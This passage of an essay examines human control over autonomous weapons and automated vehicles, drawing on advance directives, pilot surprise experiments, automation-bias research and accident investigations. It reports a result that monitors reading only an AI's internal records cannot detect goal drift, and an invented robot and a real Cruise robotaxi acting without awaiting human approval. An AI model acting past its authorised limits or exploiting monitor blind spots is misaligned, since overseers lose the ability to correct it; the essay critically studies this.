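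4. They compare different ways to achieve the objective and settle which actions the munition may take.
5. They decide which conditions should trigger each action.
6. They put the actions into sequences.
7. They write the orders, send them to the munition and check that it interprets them correctly.
8. They watch the simulated mission, adjust the settings and start again if necessary.

The commander then signs the directive, which also records the types of mission it covers, the conditions it assumes, the legal rules, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for which functions. In flight, the munition compares its sensor data with the directive, looks for a matching scenario and takes the authorised action. It keeps a record and sends it to the commander when contact is restored.

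Devitt argues that if a state can justify using an autonomous weapon in some case, it should set out the justification in a directive. She does not argue for any particular weapon. She considers a robot that searches tunnels for trapped miners less controversial.

### When the directive does not fit either

An advance control directive is still a pre-set instruction, but with many more branches than the radar operator's. Thirty yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a vehicle has stopped nearby, produce more than a billion combinations. Even if a team of lawyers thought of the right thirty conditions, it could not review every combination.

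Experience with advance care directives in medicine gives some reason for pessimism. Devitt acknowledges that a large body of evidence fails to link them to the outcomes that matter, although they have helped some patients, such as people with dementia. Decisions near the end of life change rapidly with the patient's condition, and it is very hard to discuss every combination of illness and treatment in advance. For example, a patient who refused a ventilator with terminal cancer in mind might have wanted one for two weeks of pneumonia.

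Devitt replies that autonomous systems are not human beings. An army can restrict a system to the functions for which planning works, and the system cannot change its mind or depart from the authorised actions. Restricting the system is good advice, but it amounts to setting operating limits. A system that always follows its directive avoids the failures that occur when people ignore or reconsider directives, but it makes things worse when the directive does not fit the case. A patient in that situation may at least have a relative present who can say what they would have wanted. Devitt seems to see the problem, since she also writes that autonomous systems, like commanders, need to be agile when a plan has to change.

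A directive could forbid strikes in any situation it does not describe. In an earlier chapter, *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), Devitt suggested something similar for a drone that normally confirms its targets with a human operator and outside intelligence. If it loses communications and has only its own camera and software, it may have to withdraw. This is a sensible fallback if the system can detect that its situation is unfamiliar. But the system then avoids the unanticipated case, whereas the lieutenant at the river dealt with it.

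### The robot that took the detour

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) use Devitt's term but want machines to behave more like the lieutenant. The commander expresses an intent in a form the machine can process, and the machine works out how to achieve it. Designers and military users give the machine constraints and preferences that reflect the legal, ethical and military considerations a commander would take into account, rather than trying to predict everything it will do.

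Their example is an invented robot vehicle carrying an unconscious soldier to surgery. It offers three routes, and the commander chooses a partly covered track and tells it to put concealment before speed. It must report if the risk of detection rises above a set level, and send a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. The track is dusty, so the robot slows down to stay hidden. This adds 2–3% to the journey time, a delay it may accept without asking. Then it finds a fallen tree across the track. A detour that keeps it under cover would add 7%, but its message to the commander does not get through at first. The robot takes the detour anyway, because the commander wanted to save the soldier's life, maintain cover and avoid delay. The commander receives the message while the robot is on the detour, and approves.

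The story is persuasive, but it describes an easy case. The robot had warned that debris often blocked this route, and the commander had foreseen delays precisely enough to quantify them. Waiting beside the tree would not have served any of the commander's purposes either. Suppose the commander had set the 5% limit because friendly artillery was due to shell the area shortly afterwards, but had not told the robot. If the robot took the same initiative, it might carry the patient into the barrage. Even in the original story, the commander's approval does not show that they controlled the detour, because the robot had already started it.

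Hepworth and colleagues use the story to revise Bunker's 2020 assessment of how well the principles of mission command apply to machines. Bunker answered "yes and no" for shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change all four to yes, with qualifications for understanding and initiative, and agree with Bunker that machines cannot take part in mutual trust. They also cite recent advances in artificial intelligence, but the robot in the story is invented, so it can only illustrate what following these principles would look like. They concede that researchers have measured only the human side of shared understanding, and that nobody has yet measured, formalised or even defined the machine's side.

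### Can a machine infer what its commander would want?

The fallen tree is an easy case because the stated purposes determine what the machine should do. A machine instructed to get a patient to surgery alive can infer that a detour is better than stopping.

Purposes can also conflict. Suppose the radar operator intends to clear the way for aircraft that night and to spare civilians. If a radar stands beside a clinic, the munition cannot fully serve both aims. Two conscientious officers might disagree about whether destroying that radar is worth the risk to patients, so there may be no single answer for a machine to infer. The commander's past decisions may not provide one either. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn that methods for inferring people's preferences from their behaviour are probably not sufficient, because people's planning systematically departs from the rationality these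 methods assume.

In other cases, the machine lacks the information it would need. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, prove a limit on monitoring AI systems. Suppose two runs leave identical internal records of inputs, states and outputs, but the system has drifted from its authorised goal in only one of them. A monitor that reads only these records must give the same verdict on both runs, so it will be wrong about one. Adding more monitors that read the same records does not help. Similarly, a weapon that receives identical inputs in two situations will, apart from chance, do the same thing in both, however good it is at reasoning about its commander's intent.

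Li and colleagues conclude that the missing information has to come from outside the record, and they calculate how often it should arrive. If each step has at least probability *p* of being correct when all earlier steps were correct, the chance that *L* steps in a row are correct is at least *p*^*L*. With *p* = 0.95, this lower bound first falls below one half at the fourteenth step. A commander could use such a figure to decide how often a robot should check in. But *p* has to come from experience of similar situations, and there may be none when nobody anticipated the situation.

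### The three divergences again

On the tracking view, the operator never had control over whether the munition would spare the clinic. At 14:00 the munition would already have struck a radar with patients beside it, so the fault was there from launch, and the crew only exposed it by towing the radar at 14:40. The operator would still have lacked this control if the crew had stayed put and the mission had succeeded. Suppose instead that the munition uses a camera to recognise occupied buildings and does not strike near them. It would spare the clinic even if nobody had imagined that the crew might move there, or if doctors had set up the clinic in a barn at 14:20. Provided somebody understands the munition and accepts responsibility for it, the operator has control over whether it spares the clinic throughout the flight.

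Devitt might not call this control. Her 2021 chapter discusses an arrow with stabilisers that steer it back to the path its archer chose. She describes the arrow as operating in accordance with human intent without being under human control, then asks about a projectile that aborts when a child walks into the target building. The distinction between intent and control matters if the operator's reasons change in a way the munition cannot detect. If the patients leave the clinic at 14:45 and the operator now wants the strike, the munition will still not strike. This mistake is much less serious than killing patients, but the munition is no longer tracking the operator's reasons.

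In the weather radar case, the munition is like the classifier that looked for snow. It responds to a type of signal that usually comes from military radars, but the operator's reason for attacking concerns the radars themselves. Giving the munition the commander's intent would not fix this. A munition given the goal of clearing the way for aircraft would still attack the weather station if it mistook the station's signal for that of an air-defence radar. Devitt's planning process might help more, because a simulation with every known transmitter in the area could reveal the match early enough for the directive to exclude the station.

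Both theories fail in the ceasefire case unless news of the ceasefire reaches the munition, because a radar-seeking sensor cannot detect it, however well the designers have encoded the purpose of the attack. If the planners expected a ceasefire at 15:30, they could include a directive to stop then, but the ceasefire would no longer be an unanticipated event. Otherwise, somebody has to get a message past the jamming, and the munition must be able to distinguish it from an enemy trick. Human subordinates have had the same difficulty. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant in the Philippines, dismissed leaflets announcing the end of the Second World War as enemy propaganda and kept fighting until 1974, when his former commanding officer came in person to relieve him of his orders.

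## Experiments on whether operators notice and correct unanticipated events

A supervisor adds real control only if they notice when events depart from the plan, understand what has changed and respond in time. Researchers can test this in a simulator by comparing how people handle the same event with and without warning. They have mostly studied pilots and people who run automated control systems, because both occasionally face unexpected events.

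### The same emergency, with and without warning

In 2013 Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams published a test of eighteen active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. They first presented emergencies the way airlines do in training, and all eighteen pilots responded correctly to every one. They then presented the same emergencies in circumstances unlike the usual drills, and the pilots often struggled or made critical errors. In *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, Geven says that people have to learn to recognise an emergency in its many forms, and that ordinary drills don't teach this.

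An operator's good record in drills is weak evidence that they will handle the same problem in an unfamiliar form. If every exercise marks the clinic with a large red cross on its roof, an operator can learn to abort whenever they see a red cross and still fail to recognize a clinic in a barn.

Casner and his colleagues changed the circumstances as well as the pilots' expectations, and they did not report checking whether the pilots were surprised. In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) tried to isolate surprise by giving twenty airline pilots the same stall twice. In a stall, the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. The pilots, who averaged almost 7,000 flying hours, first practised recovering from eight stalls and other upsets.

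For the expected stall, the researchers told the pilots that it would happen at a landmark about three minutes ahead. For the surprise stall, they led the pilots to believe that a different experiment, on illusions of motion, had begun. Just before the landmark they asked each pilot to rate their motion sickness on a scale mounted low down beside the throttle, and the stall began while the pilot was looking away. Half the pilots had the surprise first. Landman and colleagues then checked four parts of the standard recovery procedure:

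| Part of the procedure | Pilots who did it when expecting the stall | Pilots who did it when surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Begin by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Push down promptly and for long enough | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use the trim control to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

No pilot followed more of the procedure when surprised than when warned. The average time to a first response rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds, though looking away probably caused part of the delay. Fear does not seem to explain the difference, because the pilots' ratings of their own anxiety barely rose. One pilot said he had a different "mental image" of the coming task and "had to switch". Landman and colleagues think that people interpret events through whatever set of expectations is active at the time, and that when surprised they have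 to replace that set before the right procedure comes to mind.

The experiment is weaker evidence against human supervisors than the table suggests. Every pilot recovered safely, and the surprised pilots lost only about 190 feet more height on average. The practice session was also short, and many pilots missed parts of the procedure even when they knew the stall was coming. Landman and colleagues could not rule out that fully proficient pilots would have resisted the effect of surprise. The radar operator's task is simpler, since aborting takes one command, and a two-second delay would matter little to an operator with forty seconds to act.

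A stall is hard to miss. The control column shakes, a wing may drop, and every pilot in the experiment responded. Operators in a command post get no such warning when a crew tows a radar to a clinic. Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues (2023), in *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle*, distinguish startle, an automatic reaction to something sudden and intense, from surprise, a mismatch between what a person expects and what they perceive. The absence of something, such as a radar that is no longer in its field, can also cause surprise, but only if the person is looking at the field.

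Between 1994 and 2013, an American database of aviation incidents received 902 reports of surprise and 134 of startle, according to Diarra and colleagues. Unexpected events that surprise crews without startling them therefore seem to be more common than those that startle. The true gap may be wider, because crews that never noticed anything odd would have had nothing to report.

Operators can fail to recognise an event even when its signs are in view. In another simulator study, researchers tracked pilots' eyes during expected and unexpected emergencies. After an unexpected engine failure, the pilots' attention narrowed to part of what was in front of them. During an unexpected stall, their gaze suggested that they had not recognised what was happening. The radar operator could miss the clinic for either reason.

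### When the machine does most of the work

The pilots in Landman's test were flying by hand when the stall began, whereas the radar operator mostly watches. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that this arrangement gives people the hardest part of the job and makes them less able to do it. Designers automate the tasks they understand well enough to specify and leave the operator to deal with the rare, awkward cases that remain. Because the machine handles the ordinary cases, the operator gets little practice, and few people can keep their attention for long on a display where almost nothing happens.

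Better machines make the problem worse because their operators have less occasion to intervene. If a munition behaves perfectly on 200 flights, its operator starts the 201st without ever having aborted a real attack. Bainbridge also identified a difficulty that practice cannot remove. An organisation installs an automatic system because it does the job better than a person, then asks a person to check that it is doing the job properly. If the machine decides faster than the operator can, or uses more information, the operator can judge at most whether the result looks acceptable.

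Endsley and Kiris reported in 1995 that people who worked with more automation were less aware of the situation and did worse when they had to take over. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber found that people benefited most when the machine carried out the actions, but only while it worked. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the task themselves recovered less well. However, people were more aware of the situation and had a lighter workload when the machine chose among the options.

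A meta-analysis of 18 experiments from several fields ranked the systems in each experiment by their degree of automation, which rises when a machine does more of a given step or takes over later steps. For instance, an alarm that also recommends a response has a higher degree than one that only identifies the problem, as *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* explains. The analysts then calculated a rank correlation, which ranges from −1, if every increase in automation goes with worse performance, to +1, if every increase goes with better performance.

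| Measure | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance in routine operation | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

The pattern was stronger in six experiments where automation went from analysing information to choosing or carrying out actions. In these experiments, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. This lends some support to Amoroso and Tamburrini's preference for weapons whose operators choose the targets. However, the −0.90 seems to come from only two of the six experiments, because the others did not test what happened when people had to take over.

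Ranking also discards the size of each effect. A system that slowed people by half a second counts the same as one that slowed them by a minute, provided both differences were statistically significant. Jamieson and Skraaning, who separately examined results from complex workplaces, doubt that the method can support conclusions about how automation affects performance, workload or awareness. All but four of the experiments used students, and trained operators may not be affected as much.

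The two experiments on drones do not fit the general pattern well. In one, Air Force personnel who were new to the task planned routes for unmanned aircraft, and more automation made even their routine performance worse. In the other, people scheduled the work of several drones, and the degree of automation made no clear difference. Neither experiment found that automation reduced awareness of the situation. Earlier findings on car drivers' workload are also mixed, according to Vasta and Biondi (2025) in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*.

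A breakdown also differs from a divergence between events and what the operator anticipated. When automation stops working, the operator can at least see that there is a task to take over. A munition that dives at a radar beside a clinic is working correctly, so the operator gets no such signal.

### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias is closer to the operator's problem. People who trust a system too much make errors of omission, failing to act because the system has not alerted them, and errors of commission, following its wrong advice. An operator who sees no warning about the clinic and so does not look for one makes an error of omission. It would be an error of commission to accept the munition's labeling of the weather radar as military despite the white dome on the video.

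The meta-analysis counted both such errors and poor results on direct tests of what people knew as signs of lost awareness. Of the 11 experiments that measured awareness, five found that it fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it rose. So highly automated systems do not make every supervisor inattentive, but a government can hardly assume that supervisors will stay attentive just because the rules require supervision.

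Relying on a machine can be reasonable rather than biased. If the munition is right 99 times in 100 and its operator is right 80 times in 100, an operator who overrules it whenever they disagree will usually make things worse. Overruling it only in the one case where it is wrong is difficult, because the operator needs evidence that the munition lacks.

### How much the person contributes

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure how much a person affects what such a system does. Their model compares two amounts of uncertainty. One is how hard it is to guess whether the system will attack a given object. The other is how hard it is to guess this after learning how the machine classified the object. Any uncertainty that remains must come from the human. The person's share is

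Resp(*Z*) = H(*Z* | *Y*) / H(*Z*)

where *Z* is the final outcome (attack or no attack), *Y* is the machine's classification and H is entropy, the same measure of unpredictability that Conant and Ashby used. The share is 0 if the machine's classification settles the outcome and 1 if it has no bearing on the outcome.

Suppose the machine labels half of all objects as targets, and the operator makes the final decision, departing from the label one time in ten in each direction. Before anyone sees the label, an attack is as likely as not, so H(*Z*) is 1 bit. Once the label is known, one outcome has a 90% chance and the other 10%, and the entropy is

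−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

The operator's share is therefore about 47%. It drops to 8% if the operator departs from the label only one time in a hundred, and to zero if the operator always follows it, although a person makes the final decision in all three cases.

Douer and Meyer apply the formula to a simplified weapon whose human operator is perfectly rational and knows how good the machine is. The human and the machine see different evidence, such as an image and an electromagnetic signal. If the machine is more than twice as good as the human at telling targets from other objects, the human's share falls below 20%. If it is more than three times as good, the share is close to zero, because a rational operator almost always defers to it.

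The human's share can rise again if the operator and the designers disagree about which mistakes are worst. In one calculation, the machine was three times as sensitive as the human, and the human's share was under 10% when both had similar thresholds for attacking. It rose to between 40% and 50% when their thresholds differed by more than a factor of ten. An operator who cares far more about patients than the designers did would therefore have a real influence, even over a more sensitive machine.

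Because the model ignores time, it assigns the same share to a person who must approve each attack and to one who can only veto it. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply requiring a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". That is a fair warning about operators who have nothing to add, but the measure is also weak as a test of control. An operator who ignores the machine and flips a coin gets the maximum share of 1, so an operator with a large influence may not be using it well.

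The second weakness matters more when events diverge from the plan. Suppose one labelled target in a thousand stands beside a clinic, and the operator follows every label except in those cases. In the example above, their share would be about 0.6%, which is almost no influence, although they had prevented every strike on a clinic. The share is so low because ResQu averages over everything the system does, and a fail-safe actor matters only in the exceptions. The model also assumes that the mix of objects and the abilities of human and machine stay the same, but an unanticipated event may change them.

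ResQu suggests that people contribute when they bring information or judgement that the machine lacks, and designers can provide some of that information. An operator who sees only the munition's own label and confidence score has little basis for agreeing or disagreeing with it. Video of the surroundings from a second drone would give them one.

### What training and displays can change

Casner advised airlines to vary their drills and sometimes surprise pilots. A later experiment tested that advice on twenty airline pilots, who practised flying a twin-engine aircraft after an engine or the rudder failed. Ten practised each failure repeatedly, knowing what would happen and when. The other ten practised a mixture of failures in which the timing, the wind and the side of the failure varied, and at first they knew only that something would go wrong.

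In the final test, one engine gradually lost power during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Neither group had practised the two failures together. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four of the other eight in the predictable group lost control in the air. During practice, the varied group had generally taken longer to identify what was wrong. An army that chose between training programmes by how quickly people responded in drills might therefore pick the worse one.

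The same pilots also faced a fault unrelated to their practice, an airspeed indicator that read lower and lower. The varied group identified it after 118 seconds on average and the other group after 136, a difference that could easily be chance in groups this small. Varied practice seems to help people apply a learned principle to a new case, but this experiment gives no good evidence that it prepares them for surprises in general. A radar operator who has practised with clinics in tents, schools and office blocks may well recognise one in a barn, but that practice would probably not help them deal with a ceasefire.

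It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts, because the pilots took the test shortly after practising. Pilots can learn methods for steadying themselves after a surprise, but *Recovery from startle and surprise* notes that researchers had tested these only in simulators.

There is less evidence on displays. The analysts of the 18 experiments found no sign that clearer displays of what the automation was doing had helped people cope with failures, but they had too few experiments to conclude that displays make no difference. A display could help the radar operator most by drawing attention to a change that is easy to miss, for example by flashing when a radar is no longer where the last photograph showed it.

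An explanation of the munition's choice would help only in some cases. If the screen shows that the munition chose its target by signal alone, and that two makes of radar share that signal, the operator has a reason to look again at the white dome. But the explanation can include only what the munition has detected, so it would never mention the clinic. Software that searches the video for clinics would fill that gap, but it would risk a new error of omission. Operators who come to rely on its alarm may stop looking for clinics themselves, and then miss the one in the barn because the software missed it.

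### From the simulator to combat

People in experiments know that something is likely to happen. The simulated flights in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (2026) included more surprising events than startling ones because the researchers expected difficulty in surprising enough of the pilots. A real supervisor may watch hundreds of uneventful flights before an unanticipated event occurs. People therefore probably appear more alert in experiments than they would be in service.

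Combat also adds stress. Landman and colleagues did not rule out that the extreme stress of a real emergency would severely impair pilots, especially if they were surprised as well. Operators in combat may also face deliberate deception, which pilots in a stall do not. An enemy who knows what the operator looks for can paint over the red cross, or put one on a command post.

Other differences suggest that soldiers would do better than the participants in these experiments. Armies can train operators for months, whereas most of the automation experiments used students. An operator who could kill patients also has a stronger reason to pay attention than a participant who could lose points in a simulation. Skills learned in a simulator can carry over to real equipment. In one American experiment, training on desktop flight simulators seemed to improve pilots' ability to recover a real aeroplane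 from serious upsets. This supports using simulators to train supervisors, but it does not show that error rates in simulators predict error rates in war.

These experiments also mostly compare people with other people, such as surprised pilots with warned ones, rather than supervised weapons with unsupervised ones. Suppose that a munition finds a radar beside a clinic on ten of 1,000 flights. A supervisor who notices the clinic on only four of those ten flights would do badly in most of these experiments, but would still save four clinics that the munition alone would have hit. The drawback would be the missions that the supervisor aborts by mistake.

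That benefit depends on how commanders respond to having a supervisor. If they feel safe enough to double the search area, the munition might find twenty radars beside clinics instead of ten. The same supervisor would then miss twelve, which is more than the munition would have hit in the smaller area with no supervisor.

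## What accident investigations show about unanticipated conditions

Accidents show how people act when, unlike volunteers in a simulator, they are not expecting a test. Investigators can sometimes establish to a fraction of a second what a machine had detected, what its operators believed and how long they had to act. The main weapons cases here are three in which American crews shot down friendly aircraft. The others involve self-driving cars in Arizona and California, whose designers also had to decide in advance what the machine should do in situations they had not seen. None involves a loitering munition like the one in the radar example, but some of the same faults occurred in these machines, which were in real use.

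### A Tornado that fitted the description of a missile

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a missile from an American Patriot air-defence battery hit a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing both crew. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The Patriot's computer gave that label to anything whose flight path and other characteristics met certain criteria, which worked much like a target profile. The criteria were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, not on the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado met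 them when it began its descent.

The crew then checked whether the object was friendly. Military aircraft carry equipment called identification friend or foe (IFF), which automatically replies to a coded radio signal. The crew received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

The battery crew's belief was false, but the evidence they had supported it. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit might not display, so the airmen did not know that they were failing to answer. Aircraft with broken IFF had a procedure to follow, but the airmen could use it only if they knew about the fault. The battery could have tried an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so its crew could reach their headquarters only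 by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was largely cut off from its headquarters, not that the missile chose its own target.

If the Patriot crew had waited, the Tornado would probably have survived, because the computer would probably have reclassified it once its flight path changed. But the army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their training focused on generic threats, not on Iraqi ones or on recognising false alarms.

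*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports a milder verdict from US Central Command, whose investigators attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF and found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British board listed those rules of engagement among eight contributory factors. The two findings are compatible because a crew can correctly follow instructions that are wrong for the conditions.

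On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy, whose F/A-18 was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). According to Scharre, an operator in this shooting did not expect a battery set to "ready" to fire by itself. A better picture of the airspace might have prevented the first shooting, in which the crew was wrong about an aircraft, but the second operator also needed a better understanding of the weapon.

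### The cruiser that fired on its own side's jets

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the USS Harry S. Truman, a carrier in the same group of ships. The jet was one of a wave returning from an attack on Houthi targets in Yemen, and the cruiser's crew mistook it for an incoming missile, according to The Washington Times (2025). Both airmen ejected and survived. According to a Business Insider story reposted by Ubirata Online, the crew mistook two jets for Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles and fired at both, nearly hitting the second. The crew also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire.

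Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation, describes a rapid series of missteps after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The Navy has a code word for possible friendly fire, "Bittersweet", but by the time commanders saw what was about to happen, it was too late to use it.

Investigators were much harsher on the ship's captain than Central Command had been on the Patriot crew. They called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*, and found that action at several levels could have prevented it. In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy blamed too little joint training between the cruiser and the carrier group, a lack of cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" (sailors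 speaking up firmly when a superior is making a mistake) on the cruiser.

The Tornado's IFF had failed, which was at least unusual. In this case, American jets were returning to an American carrier after a mission against a known enemy, which is about as predictable as wartime air traffic gets, but the captain's picture of the airspace was wrong.

At the stricter levels of their scale, Amoroso and Tamburrini ask that a person decide whether to fire. People did decide to fire at the Tornado and at the jets near Gettysburg, but this safeguard gave no protection because the person either accepted the machine's mistake or made one of their own.

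### The school in Minab

At the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran in February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek wrote in November 2026 that press reports citing US officials had blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by then. Outlook India reports that Palantir, whose Maven software helped American forces select targets, says there is no evidence that its product was at fault. Anthropic's model Claude reportedly ran in Maven. The Next Web reported in June that the head of Anthropic said a human makes the final decision and did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

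No published investigation has established that AI had any role. If reports of outdated intelligence are right, the people who approved the strike were in a similar position to the radar operator at 14:41, except that their information was already wrong when they gave the order.

### A pedestrian outside the crosswalk

On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a car that Uber was testing hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with an experimental self-driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

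| Seconds before impact | The self-driving system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down towards her phone |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
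| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path and begins a one-second pause before any braking | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Takes the steering wheel |

The sensors detected the woman in plenty of time. But whenever the software changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Without that record, it could not use her steady movement across the road to predict that she would keep walking, as anyone watching her would have done. Its designers had also made no allowance for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

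Uber's engineers built in the pause deliberately because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for nothing. When a situation called for very hard braking, the system waited one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the system would not brake hard just to lessen the impact. The design therefore depended most on the operator during the pause, but the system did not alert them when it began.

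The Uber operator had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, and she was streaming a television show before the crash. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, and on the previous lap she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond in time to avoid the crash. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and it also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency.

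Uber could have foreseen a pedestrian in the middle of the block. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators said they occasionally met people crossing there or elsewhere away from crosswalks, and their training covered jaywalkers. The company had not prepared its software for such an event, which might have been defensible if it had made sure that the operators were watching. But about five months before the crash, it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, and supervisors rarely looked at recordings from the camera that filmed the operator.

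The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, a much simpler system than Uber's, might have saved the woman. Uber's system switched it off because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, and its braking prevented the collision in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British test with a real car and a dummy also found that the braking avoided the collision or greatly reduced the car's speed. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's braking on.

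### A car that pulled over too soon

A self-driving car needs a fallback for when it cannot continue driving. The usual one, which engineers call a minimal risk condition, is in practice a stable stop, preferably out of traffic. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, badly injured a pedestrian while carrying out this fallback.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from two reports that Cruise commissioned. A Nissan hit a woman who had stopped in its path and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. One-twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, and stopped only because its software detected that its wheels were slipping. It might otherwise have gone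 on for 100 feet.

The software had classified the crash as a side impact, after which pulling over would have been reasonable. Her legs were visible to one camera throughout, but the software did not recognise them as belonging to a person under the car. The investigating engineers found no hardware or software failure. The car was working as designed, as would a munition built to attack radars if it struck one beside a clinic.

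Nobody was in the car. Remote assistance contractors in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, by which time the car was already dragging the woman. They had no chance to approve the manoeuvre because the car began it without sending them a request. Koopman, who specialises in the safety of self-driving cars, thinks it should have stayed still until a person had checked the scene. He suspects that Cruise's designers were reacting to heavy criticism of earlier cars that had stopped and blocked traffic. That is plausible, but he offers no design documents to support it.

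Cruise and its critics disagree about whether anyone could have foreseen this. Exponent, the engineering firm Cruise hired, concluded that the car could not have predicted the accident, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Cruise staff called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". Koopman disputes this using Exponent's own data. Almost five seconds before the Cruise car hit the woman, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software did not account for that possibility. Even 0.78 seconds before impact, when she entered the car's lane, immediate braking would have prevented contact.

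Koopman's argument about the first impact is reasonable but holds the car to a high standard, since a good human driver might not have reacted in 0.78 seconds either. His case about the dragging is much stronger, because a designer only had to foresee that a car might hit a person and then lose track of them, not that a Nissan would throw someone into the next lane. Exponent conceded that an attentive driver would have known an impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating.

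Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. According to its recall notice, quoted by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, the software could make a car pull over "instead of remaining stationary" when pulling over was the wrong response.

### Eight hundred cars and a power cut

Two years later, cars from Waymo, another driverless taxi company, caused trouble in the same city by waiting. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car also sends a remote employee a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed and waits for the answer.

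According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company had introduced these checks early on, out of caution, and they had worked during smaller power cuts. They also worked for several hours in December. In a filing with its California regulator, Waymo (2026) dates the first dark signals to noon and the overload to about 5 p.m., when requests rose far above their usual level. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

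The queue can grow quickly. In a hypothetical example, ten employees who each take a minute to answer a request can handle ten requests a minute. If five requests arrive each minute, hardly any car waits long. If fifteen arrive, the backlog grows by five cars a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the last will get an answer in about 15 minutes. A fallback that works well for one car can therefore fail for a fleet, because it depends on cars needing help at different times, and a power cut makes them all need it at once.

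A commentary published by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that some of the waiting robotaxis were also blocking others, and that clearing such a jam may mean moving particular cars first. That is difficult if the remote staff deal with each car separately.

Waymo counted 829 of its cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. The company says not all of the stops were related to dark traffic lights, and that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

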